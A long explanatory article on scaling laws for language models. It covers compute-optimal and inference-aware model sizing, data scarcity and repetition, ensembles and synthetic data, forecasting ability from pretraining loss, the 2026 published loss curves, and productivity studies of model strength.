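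The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the size term to the data term, so each acts independently. Huang and colleagues got errors about three times larger with this simple sum than with a formula in which the larger term dominates, so that the scarcer resource determines the loss. *Skaling* also couples the two terms. When it fitted only a restricted part of one public collection, coupling reduced the error far outside that part to about a sixth of its value without coupling. When it fitted the full collection, the improvement at that distance almost disappeared.

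### Adding the cost of use

*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing the training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer also pays about 2N operations for every token its users send or receive. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore hold the loss fixed and minimize the compute over the model's whole life:

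6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model will process for users. There is no closed form for the best N, so they find it numerically. The condition at the minimum is still simple:

α × A/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × β × B/D^β

If T is small compared with 3D, this is the old condition. As T approaches 3D, the developer should accept a larger size term and make up for it by training on more text.

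Suppose a developer wants to match the 1.96 loss of the 96-billion-parameter model above and can get as much text as it needs. The table shows the solutions to the condition for three levels of demand.

| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 93 billion | 1.8 trillion | 19 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | under 0.1% |
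| 10 trillion | 48 billion | 4.3 trillion | 90 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
| 100 trillion | 29 billion | 14.5 trillion | 500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 59% |

If the developer expects little demand, it can ignore the compute needed to serve the model. If it expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, it should make the model half as large and train it on two and a half times as much text. This increases training compute by 25% but halves the compute needed to serve each token.

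Sardana and colleagues, using the original Chinchilla constants, got similar results for smaller models. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 100 billion tokens after deployment should train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times the data. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28% of the compute.

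Under the formula, a developer who wants a loss of 1.96 cannot shrink the model below 14 billion parameters, about 15% of the compute-optimal size. A smaller model has a size term above 0.143, so no amount of text can bring its loss that low. Sardana and colleagues cite Harm de Vries's earlier estimate of about 30% for this limit.

Counting money instead of operations favors small models even more. Chips reach 40% to 60% of their peak speed in training but sometimes only about 1% when a model generates its answer one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% for training and reading prompts, and 1% for generating answers. A compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that serves 2 trillion tokens takes only 1.3% more operations than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but under these assumptions it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

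The calculation requires a developer to forecast demand before training starts, and the forecast can easily be wrong. It also assumes that people will use two models of equal quality equally, although the smaller one usually answers faster and people may use it more.

Another difficulty is that the formula comes mostly from runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. To test it beyond that range, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling as they added text, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1,000 for some larger ones, but it fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios predicts. The table's row for 100 trillion tokens therefore probably somewhat overstates how well the 29-billion-parameter model would perform.

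### What developers do in practice

Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is a well-known example of long training. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 0.64 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with 18% of the training compute. Training the smaller model took about 5.9 × 10²³ more operations, but it uses 52 billion fewer operations for every token served, so it uses less compute overall after serving about 11 trillion tokens. If the formula overstates the value of the extra text, the break-even point in operations comes later. The break-even point in money comes sooner than the one in operations because chips run at lower speeds when generating text, which makes each operation saved worth more.

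Such ratios are now normal. Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models whose developers had published parameter and training token counts. Among ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the rule of 20. These counts include repeated text, but even with four passes over the data, the median would be 260 different tokens per parameter.

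### Counting parameters in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its experts, so its compute depends on the parameters each token uses, called active parameters. The chips still need enough memory to hold all of the model's parameters.

With 10²⁴ operations, a developer could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, on 4.5 trillion tokens. A dense model with the same total size uses all its parameters for every token, so the same budget would cover only 0.25 trillion tokens. The 4.5 trillion tokens come to 122 per active parameter but 6.7 per total parameter, so a tokens-per-parameter figure for a model like DeepSeek-V3 is ambiguous unless the parameter count is specified as active or total.

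The loss of a mixture-of-experts model depends on both its total and its active parameters. The inactive experts improve predictions, but less than the same number of parameters in a dense model would. One way to account for this is to find by experiment the dense model that performs equally well and use its size in the formula's size term. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model performs like a dense one with four times its active parameters. In the formula, this has the same effect as four times the compute budget. At 10²⁴ operations, the best choice becomes 49 billion active parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens, about 70 per active parameter, and the reducible loss falls from 0.143 to 0.111. Mixture-of-experts models should therefore train on more tokens per active parameter than dense ones. Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter among the published models, though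 heavy use is probably a larger reason for that ratio than the architecture.

The factor of four is only an illustration, and developers have to measure the real factor for each design. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. They point out that this work trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have made the benefit look too small.

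### How much text there is

Compute-optimal training needs more text as the compute budget grows. With the corrected constants, the optimal number of tokens is 16 trillion at 10²⁶ operations, 50 trillion at 10²⁷ and 155 trillion at 10²⁸. Training beyond the compute-optimal point requires even more.

The supply of training text grows much more slowly than the demand for it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Four times the compute calls for about twice the text, so demand roughly doubles each year. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that developers will be training on roughly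 that much between 2026 and 2032.

Forecasts of this kind depend on what counts as usable text. Muennighoff and colleagues quote a 2022 estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that year, so the predicted shortage did not stop developers from using more text. They can loosen their filters or add other languages and code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to the training text could help about as much as doubling the text, even on tests that contained only ordinary language. They also found that filtering helped mainly on noisy collections.

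Training data is already scarce for most languages. After filtering, one public web collection has only about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 5 million parameters.

### Repeating the data

A developer without enough text can train on the same text several times. Each pass over the data is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what the repeats are worth. They replaced D in the loss formula with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

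D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of 15.4. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table compares repeated text with the same amount of fresh text.

| Passes over the data | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Increase in the data term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.6% |
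| 4 | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 7% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 16% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 40% |
| No limit | 16.4 | – |

Training on a text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Returns fade quickly after about 16 passes, and according to the formula, repeating a text is never worth more than having about 16 times as much new text.

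Extra parameters also lose value when text is scarce. The formula discounts parameters beyond the best number for the unique text in the same way as repeats, but with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4, so they lose value faster. A developer with spare compute should therefore increase the number of passes faster than model size. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal model, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss.

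The formula explains 78% of the variation in loss over 182 runs, compared with 14% for one that treats repeated text as new. Its serious gap is that it cannot represent overfitting, in which too many passes can make a model memorize its training text and predict new text less well. In the formula, loss can level off with more passes but cannot rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed visibly overfitted runs before fitting it. *Practical Scaling Laws* makes a similar criticism of the original Chinchilla formula, which cannot represent overfitting and does not distinguish the total number of tokens seen in training from the number of unique tokens available.

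How soon overfitting begins depends on the amount of text per parameter. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the loss was lowest at about four passes for models of every size. On code, the best number of passes fell from 3.1 for small models to 2.5 for large ones. Twelve passes were better than one on web text but clearly harmful on code. When the amount of text was held fixed instead of growing with the model, the best number of passes fell fourfold as the models grew 16-fold. Huang and colleagues, who used at least 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, found that four passes over the same text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes over new text.

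Developers can repeat scarce text more often if they mix it with plenty of other text, which helps prevent overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, based on more than 2,000 runs, found that a small collection in a target language or subject could be reused 15 to 20 times within a larger mixture. A developer of a Slovenian model can therefore get more from 100 million Slovenian tokens by adding other text than by training on them alone.

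### Larger models and ensembles on fixed data

Kim and colleagues studied training with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, for which the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 10 million parameters. With ordinary settings, extra size soon stopped helping, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

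The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorizing. Weight decay is usually set to 0.1, but the best values here were between 0.8 and 3.2, with 8 to 16 passes over the data. The loss then fell steadily with model size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

Under this fit, even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the limit for a single model. One proposed explanation is that each model learns different useful patterns from the same text.

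| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensembles, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much text. Training the ensemble took several thousand times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens. They found a similar advantage with up to 1.6 billion tokens, so they expect it to persist with more text. Frontier developers use about 10,000 times as much text as the largest of these experiments.

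Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles with Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as using 17.5 times less data. But part of the gain came from better settings. With 4 billion training tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings.

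In November 2026, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, described a law that covers size, passes and ensembles together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R−1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1−1/M)^μ

R is the number of passes, including the first, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. The fourth is a penalty for overfitting, which is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model relative to the text. The idea for this penalty comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). The last term is the gain from the ensemble, which is zero for one model and approaches a ceiling as M grows.

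Earlier laws of this kind kept weight decay the same at every scale and predicted that loss would eventually rise with compute. Vegesna and colleagues also fitted laws for the training settings, in which weight decay rises steeply with model size and the number of passes over the data. With these settings, loss on a fixed collection of text keeps falling as compute grows, and the best model keeps getting larger.

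Their law predicts that the best model size for 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations is 1.75 quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times the 250 billion that the Chinchilla rule gives for the same amount of text. This figure counts every model in the ensemble. If each model had its own training run, 10²⁹ operations would allow only about two passes over the text, but the law calls for several. The total therefore presumably includes snapshots, which are copies saved at different points in one run and enlarge an ensemble without further training. *q0* (2026) developed this method on 100 million tokens and reported that a 1.8-billion-parameter model was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as the baseline.

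The prediction is far outside the tested range. Vegesna and colleagues tested the recommended settings at up to 16 times the compute used for fitting, and the results were within 0.01 nats of the best loss. Some of the runs used to fit the law had only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. Training a billion-parameter model for 16 passes over 50 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 10²⁹ is 20 billion times as much. A small error in any of the law's many exponents would change the recommended size enormously over such a large extrapolation. The experiments support the general advice to use larger models, stronger weight decay and ensembles when text is scarce, but they give little support for the figure of 7,000.

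Vegesna and colleagues also argue by comparison with the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections and learns language from about 200 million tokens (words or word pieces), or 500,000 connections per token. The comparison is loose because a connection between nerve cells is not the same as a parameter, and people also learn from what they see, hear and do.

Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, because every member processes every token. The recommended ensemble would take about 7,000 times as many operations per token as the 250-billion-parameter model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement among ensemble members accounts for a growing share of the reducible loss as models grow, which suggests that ensembles could become more useful at larger scales. An ensemble beats a single larger model trained with the same compute only if combining its members lowers the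 loss by more than the extra size would.

Huang and colleagues instead propose using the spare compute for latent feedback, which passes the model's final internal state for each token into its processing of the next one. Training takes 20% to 27% more compute per token, but generating an answer takes no more than before. With 400 unique tokens per parameter and a compute budget of two ordinary training passes, the method reached a given loss with 44% to 48% less compute. With only 12.5 tokens per parameter, it needed 8% more compute than ordinary training. A developer free to choose the model's size would do slightly better by using the same training compute on a larger ordinary model, so the method suits developers who need a small model that is cheap to run.

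### Synthetic data

Another way to get more text is to generate it with a model, but this text cannot supply facts that were missing from the model's training data. Earlier studies also found that models trained on the output of other models can get steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless got useful results by mixing synthetic text with real text. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. Training a model on another model's output is called distillation. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model and needed an eighth of the ensemble's compute per token to run.

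More surprisingly, text from a single 300-million-parameter model also improved a new model of the same size and design, which clearly outperformed the model that wrote it. The new model cannot have gained facts this way. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from the real text, much as an ensemble of two models would. The real text was essential in their experiments because mixing it in prevented collapse.

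Generating a token of synthetic text with the eight-model ensemble takes 4.8 billion operations, and training the 300-million-parameter model on it takes another 1.8 billion. Chips run more slowly when generating text than when training, so the gap in dollar cost is wider than the gap in operations. A developer would therefore train on synthetic text when it is short of text rather than compute, or when it expects enough use to repay the cost of a better small model.

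These experiments used a few hundred million real tokens, so they do not show how much synthetic text can add to a collection of trillions. Ardalani and colleagues' result on rewriting is also a reason for caution. If synthetic text changes the exponents of the scaling law, a developer cannot count synthetic tokens as extra D in a formula fitted to human text. The developer has to include synthetic text in its small training runs and fit the law again.

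## Predicting useful ability from training loss

A fitted scaling law predicts the loss of a training run, but customers pay for finished work, and there is no fixed rate for converting loss into useful work. For example, nobody could have worked out from the 0.03 difference in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla that Chinchilla would score 7.6 points higher on MMLU. To forecast ability, a developer has to fit a second curve that predicts test scores from loss, and then find out whether better scores make the model more useful to its users.

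### From compute to loss to test score

Early forecasts went straight from model size, data or compute to a test score. The relationship was often noisy, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, recount, so many later forecasts take two steps. The developer first predicts loss from compute with an ordinary scaling law. It then measures the losses and scores of its small models and fits a curve such as

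score = a × e^(−c × loss) + b

where b is the score of a very poor model, often the result of guessing, and a and c set how fast the score rises as loss falls.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with about 7 × 10¹⁹, 4 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²¹ operations. Under the corrected constants, the best models for these budgets have losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.20. Suppose they score 37%, 43% and 52% on a test with four options per question. The first drop of 0.2 in loss adds 6 points and the second adds 9. The curve through these points starts from 25%, the score from guessing. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, the first step predicts a loss of 1.96 and the second step predicts a score of 69%. Ten times as much compute would lower the loss to 1.91 and raise the score to 73%.

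The second step is the weaker one here. An error of 0.03 in the forecast loss changes the predicted score by about 3 points. But if the middle model had scored 42% instead of 43%, the same calculation would predict 78% for the large run, or 63% if it had scored 44%. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by 1.6 points, so a developer needs many small models and a long test before it can trust the second curve.

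People outside the company that trained a model rarely know its loss, so they use other measures. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict how well models perform as agents. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a single number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks. The team backtested the methods by using older models to predict the known scores of newer ones.

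### How a score can jump or fall while loss declines

Loss depends only on the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 29%, 21% and 20% to the three wrong ones, so it picks the right answer. A larger model assigns 34% to the right answer but 36% to one of the wrong ones. It gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.08 instead of 1.20.

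Performance on tasks with many steps can improve suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to the reducible loss, which falls by 34% with each tenfold increase in compute. The next table starts from a model that makes mistakes on 30% of steps.

| Compute, relative to the first model | Mistakes per step | Success on the whole task |
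|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 46% |

Each tenfold increase removes fewer mistakes than the last but adds more completed tasks. A developer who tested only the first two models would see almost no ability and could easily conclude that the task was out of reach. Giving partial credit for each correct step would reveal the improvement earlier. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can predict, reports that a well-chosen metric removes some but not all of this irregularity.

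### How often the method works

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues followed a simple curve when plotted against loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fit this pattern. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising abruptly. These were well-known benchmarks, so a developer choosing tests in the usual way would have the same problem.

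The choice of text for measuring loss mattered too. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models from both collections followed the same curve relating loss to performance when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models performed much better at the same loss, probably because RedPajama contains far more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it with everyday English. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training collection appeared better.

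Small details of the test can also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly with falling loss in one study but changed direction in another, which offered fewer answer choices. One study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The BoolQ case suggests that 39% may be too pessimistic for a developer who trains models over a wide range of losses. The figure also comes from one group of fairly small models, many of which did little better than guessing on the harder tasks.

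The method works better when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found similar abilities in models with equal loss when the pretraining data was the same, even if the models differed in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The method therefore suits a developer who is scaling up a settled recipe, but it is less helpful for comparing recipes that use different text, which is often the purpose of small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on text collections from different years. Comparing the models' losses on one fixed text would have been misleading, so they used benchmark scores instead, although the results were noisier.

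### The loss curves of late 2026

Until recently, outsiders could test these ideas only on small or open models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as a step towards shared limits on AI development. Its graph covers 13 released models from GPT-3.5 onwards, plus an unreleased one. OpenAI measured all of them before reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. This means the uncertainty about each token fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.2.

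OpenAI had a good reason to use private text. Public test questions and close copies of them often end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, reports that OpenAI had already made loss on held-out code a core measure for GPT-4.5. Loss also stays useful longer than most benchmarks, which stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

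METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it. The 7.1 ratio is uncertain because only a few models came out after the break. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

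The break may be a recovery from an unusually slow period. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well.

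The next few models should help distinguish between the explanations. Over the whole four years, the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI was only catching up, the decline should slow to roughly that rate. If pretraining is improving faster for a lasting reason, such as AI systems doing more of the research, the decline should stay near 0.156 a year or steepen.

Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as one would expect if OpenAI's break was partly a recovery.

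### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 900 nats for the file. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss rises to 0.947 per token. That increase of 0.047 equals about two years of progress at the slow rate. A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens would make GPT-4o look worse than it was, and could explain some of the flat period. It could not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

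OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, while Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely. Since every model is tested on the same text, an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses together and have little effect on the comparison. A greater worry is that the text is all one company's code. If OpenAI put more code in its training mix in 2026, the loss on this text would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose, much as RedPajama models have an advantage on code.

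Comparisons between companies are weaker still, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. A lower loss at one is therefore no evidence that its model predicts text better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, says that only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes depend on the text, since some code is easier to predict and leaves less room for improvement.

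### Equal loss and unequal ability

The main objection to relying on loss, according to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compares loss with a score based on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The next table gives the figures from oaoage's summary.

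| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. Lorica notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3, the best model.

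The table also contains some evidence that loss predicts ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Two models are weak evidence, but they fit the finding that loss is predictive when the rest of the recipe stays the same. Kaplan likewise calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. A developer can use loss to choose a starting point for later training, but needs a separate forecast of what that training will add.

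Trends over time also show loss and ability moving separately. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress on the index became about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss barely changed over this period, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, but neither the index nor METR's own capability measure shows a matching acceleration.

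On December 5, METR's researchers offered a possible explanation in a note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than their reports. They suggest that a model's results depend both on its loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to plan or check its work. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens in some years and from lower loss in others. Scores on a benchmark that doesn't limit output length would reflect both kinds of progress and could rise steadily throughout. This explanation fits the table above, but nobody has yet measured the two contributions separately across all 13 models.

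An industry-wide index can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by developer and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. This could mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case the second break needs no new explanation. The data are sparse, so the dates of both breaks are approximate.

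### What better models do for paid work

Benchmark scores are still only an indirect measure of economic value. The economist Ali Merali measured it directly by randomly assigning workers models of different strengths and recording the workers' output.

In the first experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 language models or without any. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute improved their speed by 12.3%, their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

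For the second experiment, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. About 90% of applicants failed the screening. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analyzing an experiment and preparing slides. Participants received $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 if an expert in their field graded it at least 5 out of 7. As before, Merali randomly assigned participants to work alone or with one of 13 models.

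Access to any model raised average grades from 3.32 to 3.91 and total earnings, including bonuses, from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. About half of the increase in earnings came from speed and half from quality.

The difference between weaker and stronger models was much smaller. Ten times the training compute reduced the time per task by 6.3%, so a 25-minute task would take 23.4 minutes, and a thousandfold increase would reduce it to 20.6. Each year of progress at the frontier reduced the time by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of that yearly gain to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress, using a model's release date as a proxy for the latter. The 44% would also include much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect.

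The split is imprecise because newer models usually had more compute, and with only 13 models it is hard to separate the two effects. The yearly effect on time was only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Among workers who had a model, compute had no statistically significant effect on earnings or quality.

The result for quality is surprising because the models' unaided work improved steadily with compute. Merali suggests that people stop improving their work once it seems good enough, so a stronger model saves them time without making the work better. If so, a firm that tested models only on their own could overestimate the benefit of a better one. But the translators' grades rose with compute, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how people check the output.

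The experiment also found a gain of only $0.34 a minute on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, compared with $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. Merali warns that the results may understate what the models could do, because participants used a text chat window with limited access to tools. The experiment provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which operate software themselves and often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

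### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the 2025 Forethought essay that is the source of the million-to-one figure, Ord observes that adding compute reduces loss at a terrible rate, yet has produced impressively capable models. One or both of these observations must be less simple than it seems.

Part of the answer is that loss is a poor scale for judging ability. The part of the loss that scaling can remove is much smaller than the total, and in tasks with many steps, small reductions in mistakes can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The 20-step example shows how this could happen, and the gains of Chinchilla over Gopher and of GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o are consistent with it. But OpenAI's steep decline in loss in 2026 produced no visible jump in the capability index, which suggests that small drops in loss do not always bring large gains in ability. The index is an imperfect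 measure, because its points have no natural unit and equal increases need not mean equal gains in usefulness.

Many of the gains also did not come from lower loss. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is the clearest example. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning produced most of the gains in OpenAI's models from 2023 to late 2025, so the rapid gains in ability hardly conflict with poor returns in loss. How much those methods cost as they scale is a separate question.

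The 2026 curves are evidence that pretraining can still improve quickly, but they don't test Ord's claim about how much compute improvement takes, because their horizontal axis is time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wishes for the same graph with training compute on it. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the 19% fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would take about 70 times the compute. But better data and methods must have produced some of the fall, and the exponent for OpenAI's code may be different.

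Merali's results suggest that working time, like loss, improves slowly with compute. Ten times the compute saves 6.3% of the time, a smaller proportional gain than the 11% reduction in loss under the 2020 law. A gain this small can still be worth buying if enough people benefit from it. Suppose 100,000 analysts each work 2,000 hours a year at $60 an hour, which costs $12 billion in total, and better models speed up all their work by as much as they sped up the tasks in the experiment. At the invented price used earlier, one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations adds $9 million to the cost of training and saves $756 million of working time a year. The next tenfold increase costs another $90 million and saves another $708 million a year. The one after that costs $900 million and saves $664 million a year, so it takes about 16 months to pay for itself, even if the developer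 could charge for the entire saving and running the model cost nothing.

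## Deciding how much to spend on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning

After pretraining, a developer can improve a model further by spending more on reinforcement learning, which it pays for once, or by letting the model reason longer, which adds to the cost of every request. Developers usually do both, because models such as o1 and o3 learned to make good use of long reasoning through reinforcement learning. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this training added only about 1% to the cost of building the first reasoning models. Most of their headline gains, however, required about 30 times as many tokens per answer.

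The developer in the earlier example spent $3 million on building its model and pays 14 cents per million tokens to run it. If customers' requests take a trillion tokens, running the model costs $140,000. If every answer becomes 30 times as long, the same requests cost $4.2 million, more than the developer spent on building the model.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In the usual form of this training, the model writes several answers to a problem, often 16, and a program scores each one. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the pretrained model already solves occasionally.

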